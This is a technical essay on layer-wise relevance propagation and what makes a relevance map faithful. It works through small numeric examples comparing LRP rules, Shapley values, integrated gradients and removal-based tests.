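Another example, meant to show that ignoring position makes an explanation unfaithful, fails because its proof leaves out the softmax. The model has two tokens and one attention layer, whose query, key and value weights are all zero. The attention scores depend only on the distance between the tokens, and both values equal the same bias b. Existing rules assign zero relevance to both tokens, which would be wrong if the output depended on position, as it does in the proof. But a softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so the output is b at any distance, and zero relevance is correct for both tokens and their positions.

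### Conservation at every operation

Software for LRP has usually needed new rules for each type of layer, which makes it hard to keep up with new transformer designs. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias introduced in December 2025, instead assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. It follows the computation graph, the record of operations that deep learning software keeps to calculate gradients. With rules for 47 operations, it can handle many architectures without code written for each one.

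The graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software doesn't store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder called a Promise, continues down the graph until it finds a stored activation, and recomputes the missing values from there. It then divides the relevance and passes the shares down to the point the search had reached. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms, as Otsuki and colleagues did for skip connections.

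Lee and Millan Arias state that, for each operation, the relevances of the inputs should add up to the same total as those of the outputs. If every rule satisfied this equation, the total relevance, including whatever ends at biases and other constants, would stay the same through the whole backward pass, by the same argument as for layers. But AttnLRP's softmax rule, which they adopt, doesn't satisfy it.

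The complexity theorem bounds the time and memory the method needs, and shows that the time grows with network size as it does for an ordinary backward pass. It doesn't guarantee conservation, and its proof doesn't involve relevance totals.

To show how widely the method applies, Lee and Millan Arias counted the operations it could handle in 15 models, including language, image and audio networks. The method had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes in the computation graphs, or 99.92%. This percentage measures whether a rule exists, not whether the rule conserves relevance, so every softmax counts as covered. It also gives each node equal weight, so coverage could be above 99% even if a single unsupported operation blocked all the relevance in a network because every path ran through it.

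The other results in their tables are faithfulness scores, speed and memory use, none of which measures how much relevance reached the inputs. Their test on an image transformer also avoids the softmax problem, because they sent relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer and skipped the softmax. A direct check of conservation would add up the relevance at the inputs and at every constant where it stops, and compare the sum with the logit. That calculation would need a separate entry for the relevance missing at each softmax.

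## What it means for a relevance map to be faithful

A full account of where relevance went, including at every bias and softmax, would show that an implementation of LRP conserves it, but not that each input received the right share. In the two-input network at x = (1, 2), LRP-0 and the positive-only rule both distribute the full score of 5, yet they disagree about whether x2 counted for or against it. We can call one map more faithful only if we specify what its relevance values should match.

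### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model reached its answer.

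They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of quality, because anyone who could tell whether a heatmap matched the model wouldn't need the heatmap. By this standard, the finding that one LRP rule's maps align well with handwritten digits is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network relied on the background, a faithful heatmap would highlight the background.

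What faithfulness itself requires is less settled. The usual description is that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, but Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of such a process or of how to compare two of them. Researchers have meant at least four things:

- Matching removal effects. The relevance of input i equals f(x) − f(x without i), the amount by which the score falls when that input is removed. A stricter version demands the same of every set of inputs: the relevances in the set add up to the fall in the score when the whole set goes.
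- Predicting changes. The relevances predict how the score responds to many different perturbations of the input, with as little error as possible.
- Matching the internal computation. The amount assigned to each neuron and each connection equals the effect of that neuron or connection on the score.
- Depending only on the function. Two networks with the same output for every input get the same map.

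The two-input network is small enough to test all four, with "removed" meaning "set to zero".

### Removal effects, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Everything about removal follows from four scores:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 | 7 | 5 |

Removing x1 lowers the score from 5 to 2, so its removal effect is 3. Removing x2 raises the score from 5 to 7, so its removal effect is −2. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these effects, also called leave-one-out scores, as the reference that LRP should approximate. Computing them requires a forward pass for every input, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

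The Shapley value of each input is its average effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding x1 first raises the score from 0 to 7, and adding it second raises the score from 2 to 5, so its Shapley value is (7 + 3)/2 = 5. For x2 the two effects are 2 and −2, which average to 0. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives 7 for x1 and −2 for x2, as computed earlier.

| Map | x1 | x2 | Sum |
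|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

LRP-0 matches the removal effect of x2 because both hidden neurons stay active as x2 falls from 2 to 0, so the score changes at a constant rate and gradient times input predicts the change exactly. As x1 falls from 1 to 0, h1 switches off at x1 = 2/3. The score drops at a rate of 7 until then and at a rate of 1 afterwards, for a total of 3, while LRP-0 applies the rate of 7 all the way to x1 = 0. The positive-only rule matches the removal effect of x1 because removing x1 eliminates everything h1 contributed to the score, and the rule assigns all of h1's relevance to x1.

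The Shapley value of x2 is zero even though removing x2 changes the score by 2. This doesn't break the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires a nonzero attribution only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. But a reader would be wrong to take the zero to mean that x2 has no influence on this network's score.

### Why removal effects miss the total

The removal effects sum to 1 because the two inputs interact. Alone, x1 produces a score of 7 and x2 a score of 2, but together they produce 5, which is 4 less than 7 + 2. Their interaction is

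J = f(x1, x2) − f(x1, 0) − f(0, x2) + f(0, 0) = 5 − 7 − 2 + 0 = −4

It arises in h1, where x2 subtracts from the signal of x1 but can't push the neuron below zero when x1 is absent. Adding the two removal effects and rearranging gives

[f(x) − f(0, x2)] + [f(x) − f(x1, 0)] = f(x) − f(0) + J

so the sum is 5 − 4 = 1. The interaction disappears when either input is removed, so both removal effects include it and their sum counts it twice.

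Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend this to any number of inputs. They write the output as its baseline value, plus an independent effect for each input, plus an interaction for each set of two or more. In their example, the score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three present the score is 5. The removal effects are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp, a total of 9, because all three objects get the full interaction of 2. The Shapley value splits it equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the other two get ⅔ each. In general, an interaction among m inputs enters the sum of removal effects m times, so the sum exceeds f(x) − f(0) by m − 1 times that interaction. (When the interaction is negative, as in the two-input network,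 the sum falls short.)

The maps in the table differ in how they assign the −4 interaction. LRP-0 and integrated gradients assign all of it to x2, the positive-only rule assigns all of it to x1, and the Shapley value assigns half to each. Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give each independent effect to its own input and divide each interaction completely among the inputs involved in it. All three splits meet these principles, but the removal effects don't, because they count the interaction twice. The principles don't determine which of the three splits describes the network best.

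No map can satisfy every removal test here. The relevances must sum to 1 to match the effects of removing each input alone, but to 5 to match the effect of removing both together. With ten inputs, a map has only ten relevances to match the effects of 1,023 possible removals. Ancona and colleagues describe a family of conditions, one for each number of inputs removed, in which completeness is the condition for removing all of them. They prove that the methods they compare satisfy the whole family only where the model behaves linearly.

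### Predicting many changes at once

If exact agreement is out of reach, the size of the error can still be measured. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an explanation Φ as

E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random perturbation subtracted from the input, and E is the average over perturbations. Φ is an attribution per unit of input, so LRP-0's relevances of 7 and −2 become 7/1 = 7 and −2/2 = −1 before the calculation. When I removes whole inputs, the product I·Φ is just the sum of the relevances removed.

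Suppose the perturbation is equally likely to remove x1, x2 or both. The true falls in the score are 3, −2 and 5:

| Map | Predicted for x1 | Predicted for x2 | Predicted for both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | 5 | 5.33 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 |
| Removal effects | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5.33 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Lowest possible | 4.33 | −0.67 | 3.67 | 1.78 |

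The map with the lowest infidelity sums to 3.67, so it does not conserve the score of 5. Raising its total to 5 would worsen its predictions for the single removals by more than it would improve its prediction for removing both inputs. Under this reading of faithfulness, conserving the score makes a map less faithful whenever inputs interact.

The result depends on which perturbations are used. Yeh and colleagues show that if the only perturbation is moving the whole input to the baseline, an explanation has the lowest infidelity exactly when it is complete. In that case, no map has lower infidelity than the flat map (2.5, 2.5). The removal effects are optimal when inputs are removed one at a time, and the Shapley values are optimal when sets of inputs are removed with a particular weighting. This weighting is infinite for removing all the inputs, which Sarpong and Commey describe as imposing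 completeness as a hard constraint. LRP-0 is exact for perturbations too small to switch h1 off. For example, lowering x1 by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.7.

Changing the perturbation can even reverse a ranking. If only x2 is removed, LRP-0 has no error and the positive-only rule has an error of 16. If only x1 is removed, the errors are swapped. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, found such reversals between infidelity and two common removal tests, one that deletes the highlighted inputs and one that keeps only those inputs. They argue that these tests disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. What a heatmap is meant to show isn't specified in the heatmap itself, so someone has to decide that before a test can check it.

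One case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley shares of the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. An applicant might read the notice as an account of that gap, or as advice on which single change would have helped most. When factors interact, the one with the largest share may not be the one whose change would have helped most.

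Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form and concluded that all eight measure accuracy against the model's scores at the input and at comparison inputs. But that form admits only tests that compare scores, so it doesn't cover how well an explanation matches the network's neurons. The researchers mention agreement with the internal computation as a possible rival conception of faithfulness.

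### Inside the network

We can apply the removal test to connections as well as inputs. Cutting the connection from x1 to h1 leaves h1 with a sum of −2, so h1 switches off and the score falls from 5 to 3. Cutting the connection from x2 to h1 instead raises h1 to 3 and the score to 9.

| Connection | Effect of the connection on the score | LRP-0 | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
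| x2 to h1 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule is right about three of the four connections, and all the disagreement is at h1. The hidden neurons' relevances of 2 and 3 are also correct, because removing h1 or h2 lowers the score by exactly that neuron's relevance.

One could object that cutting a connection changes the computation the map is meant to describe. In the actual forward pass, h1 added 3 and −2, and the output doubled the result. Doubling each term gives 6 and −4, which are LRP-0's values. If matching the internal computation means reporting these terms, LRP-0 is perfectly faithful in this network, but only because its rule is defined by the same terms, so LRP-0 could never fail the test.

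The requirement that a map depend only on the function pulls in another direction. For inputs that are zero or positive, this network has the same output as the original:

f = 3·max(0, 3·x1 − x2) − max(0, x2 − 3·x1) − 2·max(0, x1) + 2·max(0, x2)

At (1, 2) the four terms are 3, 0, −2 and 4, which sum to 5. LRP-0 again gives 7 and −2, because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks and the gradient depends only on the function. The positive-only rule at the hidden layer now gives 1 and 4 instead of 3 and 2, with the same total. Removal effects, Shapley values and integrated gradients can't change, because they are defined by the function alone.

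But the connection from x2 to the neuron max(0, 3·x1 − x2) now has an effect of −6 instead of −4, so an explanation that reports the effects of connections must differ between the two networks. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the requirement for identical explanations to an assumption that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning. Whether a method is wrong to explain the two networks differently depends on whether the explanation is about the function or about the network that computes it.

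### Where the readings agree

Much of this disagreement disappears when inputs don't interact. Suppose f(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_n(x_n), where each g_i is zero at zero. Removing input i lowers the score by g_i(x_i), whatever the other inputs are. The Shapley value averages this amount over all orderings of the inputs, so it is also g_i(x_i). Integrated gradients from zero gives the same result, because it integrates the slope of g_i from 0 to x_i.

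LRP-0 also assigns g_i(x_i) to each input if the additive function is a ReLU network without biases. Doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its output. Setting all inputs but one to zero shows that each g_i also doubles when its input doubles, so g_i is a straight line from zero to x_i. LRP-0 computes the slope of this line times x_i, which equals g_i(x_i). This argument fails for networks with biases. For example, the saturating function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is additive because it has only one input, but at x = 2 that input has a removal effect of 1 and an LRP-0 relevance of 0.

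Relevances that sum to the score aren't necessarily correct, but the intuition that they are probably comes from this additive case. In a linear model such as 7·x1 − x2, the LRP-0 relevances at (1, 2) are 7 and −2. They equal the removal effects, predict the effect of removing any set of inputs, and sum to the score of 5. Jacovi and Goldberg identify independent contributions as an assumption behind heatmaps in general. The total is correct here because each relevance is correct. The positive-only rule assigns 5 and 0 in the same model, which also sum to the score but don't equal the removal effects.

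### Faithful to the model, wrong about the data

A map can pass all of these tests and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The target z is either 1 or −1, and the two inputs are x1 = z + η and x2 = η, where η is noise. The model f = x1 − x2 cancels the noise and recovers z exactly, although x2 by itself carries no information about z. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

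If z = 1 and η = 4, then x = (5, 4) and f = 1. LRP-0 gives relevances of 5 and −4, the same as the removal effects, the Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero. If η = −4 instead, the input is (−3, −4), the score is still 1, and the relevances are −3 and 4. Both maps describe the model correctly, but the suppressor appears to be evidence against the class in the first and for it in the second, even though the target is the same.

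Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts for age, and an attribution method will then mark age as important. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might therefore reject the model, or a researcher might report age as a new risk factor. The paper lists LRP, Shapley values and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors such as age. LRP was also among the methods that failed to disregard suppressors in the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), though that study cautions that their effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

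Age becomes informative once blood pressure is known. Of two patients with the same high reading, the younger is more likely to be ill, because age explains less of the reading. *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines suppressors through this effect, known as collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated when we hold fixed something they both influence.

Removal tests can't detect the problem. Wilming and colleagues calculated that dropping the suppressor increases the model's error, so these tests rate it as important. They also describe a method that scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the minimal example, x1 scores 1 and the suppressor, x2, scores 0. These scores correctly show which measurement is associated with the target, but as a description of the model they omit x2, which the model subtracts.

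Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. If the noise changed, x1 and x2 would change together and the output would stay the same. Setting x2 to zero while x1 remains at 5 raises the output from 1 to 5, but the input (5, 0) could never occur in this data because it would require z = 5. The objection is sound for someone asking about disease. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails and reads zero is asking about that input, so for the engineer the relevance of −4 is correct.

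## The argument from conservation to faithfulness, premise by premise

A correct total doesn't show that any single relevance is right. Defenders of LRP have a better argument, though, in which conservation is only one of four premises:

1. The network's output score is what needs explaining.
2. At each neuron, the propagation rule divides the neuron's output among its inputs in the way those inputs produced it.
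3. If every local division is correct, the resulting map of the inputs is correct as well.
4. Conservation ensures that nothing is added or dropped on the way down.

If all four premises are true, the input relevances faithfully explain the score. The last three are trivially true for a linear model without a bias term, because it has only one neuron, whose inputs contribute independently. For a deep network, each of the four premises needs separate justification.

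### The score as the thing to explain

Bach and colleagues had in mind a classifier with a single output and a threshold at zero. A positive score meant the object was present, a negative score meant it was absent, and zero was the point of greatest uncertainty. Because the decision depends only on the score, explaining the score also explains the decision.

Most classifiers instead have one logit per class and a softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The softmax divides exp(f_i + g) by the sum of all the exp(f_j + g), so the factor exp(g) cancels. The training loss also stays the same, but each logit changes by g and its gradient by the gradient of g. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on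 their own".

Suppose the score of the two-input network is the logit for "cat", and a second logit, for "dog", equals x1 + x2. At x = (1, 2) the logits are 5 and 3, which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Now add 4·x2 to both logits. LRP-0 gives these relevances:

| | Logit | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat, after the addition | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Dog, after the addition | 11 | 1 | 10 |
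| Cat minus dog, before or after | 2 | 6 | −4 |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, and LRP-0 conserves the logit in both, but x2 counts against "cat" in the first and in favour of it in the second. If g is the negative of the cat logit, the new cat logit is zero for every input, so there is no relevance to distribute.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. After a small change to the network, heatmaps of the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whichever class they were meant to explain, while heatmaps of the probabilities stayed the same. The study focuses on gradient-based methods but argues that its reasoning extends easily to LRP and DeepLIFT.

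The natural reply is to explain the difference between two logits. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so adding g doesn't change it. In the last row of the table, g has cancelled, and x2 counts against "cat" by 4 units in both networks.

Subtracting two finished heatmaps works for LRP-0 but not for every rule. Suppose two hidden neurons contribute 8 and −3 to the cat logit, a third contributes 3 to the dog logit, and a fourth adds g = 8 to both. The positive-only rule gives the fourth neuron half of the cat logit of 13, or 6.5, and 8 of the dog logit of 11. Subtracting the heatmaps leaves it with −1.5, although it has no effect on the difference between the logits. To avoid this, one has to subtract the two logits' weights before the backward pass, which makes the fourth neuron's weight zero.

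Explaining a difference also requires choosing a comparison. The reasons for classifying an image as a cat rather than a dog may differ from the reasons for classifying it as a cat rather than a fox, and in a network with 1,000 classes, each class has 999 such comparisons.

Another defense of the single logit is that nobody adds arbitrary functions to a trained network. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of logits look so orderly in practice. They note that exp(f_i(x)) can be read as an unnormalized estimate of the joint density of image x and class i. In their experiments, training a network to improve this estimate's fit to the data made its gradients more informative, and worsening the fit made them less informative. If they are right, the map of a logit partly describes what makes an image typical of its class, which isn't the same as what separates that class from other classes.

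The objection doesn't apply to networks that predict a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, because the user wants that number itself. It also doesn't apply to classifiers that turn each logit into a probability separately, because adding to a logit then changes the probability. For softmax classifiers, the choice between explaining logits and probabilities can affect how well an attribution method performs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on averaging gradients along a path did better when applied to logits, while methods based on class activation maps, which weight a late layer's feature maps, did better with probabilities.

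### Dividing a neuron's output among its inputs

In the forward pass, neuron i sends the message a_i·w_ik to neuron k. Bach and colleagues argue that the backward pass should reflect these messages, and LRP-0 does so by returning relevance in the same proportions. This is the defence of the second premise, and it relies little on conservation.

Bach and colleagues show how little with a counterexample. Take a linear classifier without a bias, and let each input receive the score multiplied by the absolute size of its contribution, divided by the sum of all the absolute sizes:

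R_i = f(x) · |z_i| / Σ_h |z_h|

With contributions of 3 and −1, the score is 2 and the relevances are 2·3/4 = 1.5 and 2·1/4 = 0.5. These add up to the score, but the map shows the second input as supporting the score when it actually lowered it. This formula gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems. They also acknowledge that conservation doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful explanation, and this example supports that. Both DynamicLRP and ratio-based splitting for residual networks nevertheless use the same formula at additions.

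Conservation fixes only the total that each neuron passes down. In a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, a backward pass must assign an amount to each of 1,001,000 connections, but local conservation gives only 1,001 equations. To determine the rest, LRP's defenders have offered an ordering constraint, proportionality and Taylor expansions.

The ordering constraint, under which a larger positive contribution never receives less relevance than a smaller one, is too weak to exclude the formula with absolute values, because it applies only to positive contributions. A requirement on signs would exclude this counterexample. When a neuron's sum is positive, an input that contributed negatively would have to receive relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's. Bach and colleagues describe this property of LRP-0 and want the signs of pixel relevances to show support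 and opposition, but they explicitly decline to make the sign reversal a constraint on LRP.

Proportionality has a better justification. If we replace two inputs of a neuron with a single input that contributes their sum, the neuron computes the same value, so it seems reasonable that the merged input should receive the two old shares combined. The formula with absolute values doesn't meet this requirement. If the contribution of 3 comes from two inputs that contribute 4 and −1, the formula gives them 1.33 and 0.33, a total of 1.67 instead of the 1.5 it gives the merged input.

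LRP-0 passes, and if shares vary continuously with the contributions, it is the only conserving rule that does. Merging all of a neuron's inputs except one shows that the remaining input's share can depend only on its own contribution and on the neuron's sum and relevance. Merging two inputs then shows that the share for a contribution of a + b equals the share for a plus the share for b. Shares must therefore be proportional to contributions, and conservation sets the constant of proportionality to R_k/z_k.

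This argument supports LRP-0, which many users avoid because its maps are often noisy. The positive-only rule fails the merging test. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3, −2 and 1, the rule gives the third input a quarter of the relevance. Merging the first two inputs into one that contributes 1 raises the third input's share to a half.

The Taylor argument was meant to justify a wider range of rules, each based on a different choice of root point, a point where a neuron's relevance is zero. Montavon and colleagues call this choice a free variable of the method. They say that a good root point for a whole image removes the object and leaves its surroundings alone. It is much less clear what removing the object would mean for a neuron in the middle of a network. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, by Sixt and Landgraf, concludes that there is no principled way to choose the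 root points or the rules. The original criterion, that a root point lie within the range of values a layer's inputs can take, allows many root points. Sixt and Landgraf also quote later guidance on LRP that recommends asking the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. That tests plausibility and can't show that the rule divides a neuron's output among its inputs according to what each contributed.

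Achtibat and colleagues distinguish conservation from faithfulness in the paper that introduced AttnLRP. They hold that conservation makes relevances interpretable by relating their scale to the output. They treat every decomposition that conserves relevance as a candidate, but a faithful one must also approximate the original function's behaviour as closely as possible.

### From correct steps to a correct map

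Even if relevance is divided correctly at every neuron, the divisions must still combine into a correct account of the whole network. For LRP-0 in ReLU networks they combine well, because the result equals gradient times input regardless of how the layers are arranged. No comparable result exists for most other rules, and the combination can go wrong when activations are multiplied together.

You et al. use the function x1·x2·x3 at the point (2, 3, 4), where its value is 24. One network can compute it as (x1·x2)·x3 and another as x1·(x2·x3). The uniform rule from AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. In the first network, x3 receives 12 units of relevance, and x1 and x2 receive 6 each. In the second, x1 receives 12, and x2 and x3 receive 6 each.

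| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| All three factors in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Removal effects | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both networks conserve relevance at every step and have the same outputs and gradients for every input, but the relevances of x1 and x3 are swapped between them. The discrepancy grows as the product gets longer. If a network multiplies ten numbers one after another, the last factor receives half of the relevance and each of the first two receives 1/512.

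Each step is correct in the sense that its equal split is the Shapley value of a two-factor product with a baseline of zero. The problem comes from nesting one Shapley value inside another. The Shapley value of the whole product averages over all six orders in which the three factors could arrive, and the last factor to arrive always raises the product from 0 to 24. Each factor is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 8. The first network's backward pass treats x1 and x2 as a unit, so it averages over only the four orders in which these two arrive next to each other. x3 is last in two of those four, so it gets half of the 24. The grouping of x1 and x2 comes from the order of multiplication, not from the values 2, 3 and 4.

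A defender of LRP can answer that the two networks perform different computations, one 6·4 and the other 2·12, so explanations of those computations may differ too. This reply is reasonable for the rewritten version of the two-input network, because its connections have different effects from the original's.

For the product, it is unclear what fact about the computation the numbers 12 and 6 represent. Setting x1, x3 or the intermediate product to zero removes the whole 24 in either network. The relevances differ only according to how many multiplications lie between an input and the output, and few readers of a heatmap would take relevance to mean that. The order of multiplication may also be chosen for convenience. In attention without a softmax, programmers can multiply queries, keys and values in whichever order runs faster. You and colleagues found that this choice also changes the relevances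 in small trained networks of this kind. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so the example doesn't transfer directly, though they suspect a similar problem there.

Another reply is to merge layers before running LRP. If the network multiplies all three factors in one operation, the uniform rule of Achtibat and colleagues gives each factor a third, or 8 units, whatever order the original code used. Merging also helps with batch normalization, a fixed rescaling that one can fold into the weights of the neighbouring layer. There too, LRP can produce different maps for the separate and merged versions of a network.

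Merging works only where someone can recognize that two steps form one simple operation. It stops at a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and there is no obvious standard form for all the ReLU networks that compute the same function. Taken to its limit, the proposal would merge the whole network into a single step. Explaining that step would require finding a root point for the entire network or calculating its Shapley values, and LRP works layer by layer to avoid such calculations.

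Deep Taylor decomposition is the most ambitious attempt to justify combining the steps, since it applies Taylor's theorem at every layer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the argument for this rests on an analogy with divide-and-conquer methods. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four particular axioms, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

They also prove that the theory faces a dilemma. Suppose the relevance of a neuron with activation a is c·(a − r(a)), where r(a) is the root point chosen for that activation. To pass relevance further down, the method differentiates this expression and gets c·(1 − r′(a)). If the root point doesn't change when a changes slightly, r′ is zero and the finished map is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point, which is gradient times input when the root points are at zero. If the root point changes with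 a, the result depends on r′. The theory restricts where root points lie but not how fast they change with a, so different values of r′ at different neurons can produce any map, and the theory can justify any explanation.

In practice, the rules avoid these derivatives by treating a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf note that this holds at best within one linear region, the set of nearby inputs for which the same neurons stay active and the gradient doesn't change. They tested the assumption on a randomly initialized three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs. Under each of the four rules they tested, including LRP-0 and the positive-only rule, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay outside its region. Some even had the same network output as the input, so the distance between the two points couldn't account for the output.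 The test refutes the claim that the rules follow from Taylor's theorem, though one untrained network isn't enough to determine how often this happens in general.

### Nothing added, nothing dropped

Biases, stabilizers and softmax layers all break the fourth premise to some degree. But even perfect conservation permits any transfer of relevance between a neuron's inputs, because it rules out only a net gain or loss at the neuron. In the 2015 counterexample, the true contributions are 3 and −1, but the map shows 1.5 and 0.5, so 1.5 units have moved from the first input to the second.

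Local conservation confines each transfer of relevance to the inputs of one neuron. In an early convolutional layer, this keeps relevance within a small patch of the image. But in a fully connected layer, or an attention layer that covers the whole text, a transfer can move relevance from any input to any other.

The fourth premise also adds less to the argument than it seems to. If each local division gives every input exactly its part of the neuron's output, the parts already sum to that output. Conservation therefore follows from the second and third premises, and it doesn't imply faithfulness without them. Someone who doubts that the division is correct can't use the sum as evidence for it.

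### Conservation as a necessary condition

A weaker claim is that a faithful map must conserve relevance, even if many unfaithful maps do too. Whether this is true depends on what relevance means. If it means a share of the score, conservation is necessary by definition. If it means the effect of removing an input, conservation is usually wrong. When x1·x2·x3 equals 24, removing any one factor takes the product to zero, so each removal effect is 24 and the three sum to 72. A map forced to sum to 24 must understate at least one of them.

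Many uses of heatmaps need only the ranking of the inputs. Multiplying every relevance score by 3 breaks conservation but leaves the ranking unchanged, so conservation isn't necessary for these uses either.

The sum is still worth checking when a method claims to divide the score, because a wrong total proves there is a fault in the implementation, the rule or the accounting for biases. For example, this check would catch relevance being doubled at every skip connection.

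### A guard against invented relevance

Blücher, Kades and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning* that conservation keeps explanations from different layers closely related and "prohibits additional sources of relevance" during the backward pass.

How much protection conservation gives depends on the signs of the relevance values. If a rule never produces negative relevance and the score is positive, no input can receive more than the score, and relevance given to one input is unavailable to the others. If both signs are allowed, a neuron can assign a large positive share as long as a negative one offsets it, as happens in LRP-0 when contributions nearly cancel. Even with non-negative shares, the flat rule gives relevance to inputs whose weights are zero. To prevent this, a rule must also give no relevance to inputs that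 contribute nothing.

In the study by Blücher and colleagues, LRP led to a correct conclusion, which a further experiment supported. They trained networks to recover a parameter of a simulated physical system from its state. The first network used quantities that physicists already knew, such as the magnetization, and did poorly in one of the system's three phases. A second network used the raw simulation data and did well in all three. LRP assigned most of the relevance in the difficult phase to one of the second network's filters, and the researchers constructed a new quantity from that filter's weights. When they added this quantity to the first network's inputs, it became about as accurate as the second network in the difficult phase.

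This is strong evidence that LRP had found something the second network relied on, because the researchers used the map to make a prediction that could have failed. They also compared the first network's relevances with the feature contributions of a random forest, a method that works on different principles, and found similar patterns. Neither check depends on the relevances having the right total.

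### A common scale

Conservation is more useful for adding up relevances within groups and comparing the totals. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) studied how much the English source sentence and the prefix each contribute when an English-to-French transformer chooses a new word. The prefix is the part of the French translation that the model has already written. A model that neglects the source may produce fluent text with little connection to the original.

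Voita and colleagues start from the highest logit, scale its relevance to 1, and propagate it backward. At each layer of the part of the network that writes the translation, some relevance passes to the part that reads the source. The total in the writing layers therefore falls from layer to layer, but the relevance of all source and prefix words together should still be 1. This lets them track the source's share from word to word. Averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. It dropped sharply when they replaced the prefix with a random sentence, even if the prefix was only one word long. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

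Voita and colleagues argue that conservation sets LRP apart from methods that measure importance in abstract units, because LRP gives the proportion of each word's influence. Yet the proportion also depends on the propagation rule. They chose to count only positive contributions after looking at heatmaps from a version that gave positive and negative contributions equal weight and judging its patterns unreasonable. For a single neuron to which the source contributes 3 and the prefix −1, four conserving rules give four answers:

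| Rule | Source | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 150% | −50% |
| Positive contributions only | 100% | 0% |
| Absolute values, as in the 2015 counterexample | 75% | 25% |
| Half of the relevance to each sign, all shares positive | 50% | 50% |

A figure such as "the source contributes 75%" therefore depends on both the network and the rule. Comparisons under one fixed rule are safer, and the main findings of Voita and colleagues are of this kind. These comparisons would still mislead if the balance of positive and negative contributions changed systematically across a sentence, because the rule would then distort some positions more than others.

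The problem with the first premise also applies to shares of a logit. In the example with "cat" and "dog", the relevance of x2 goes from −40% of the cat logit to 46% when both logits gain the same amount. A translation model also chooses words with a softmax, so in principle one could change the source's share without changing any translation.

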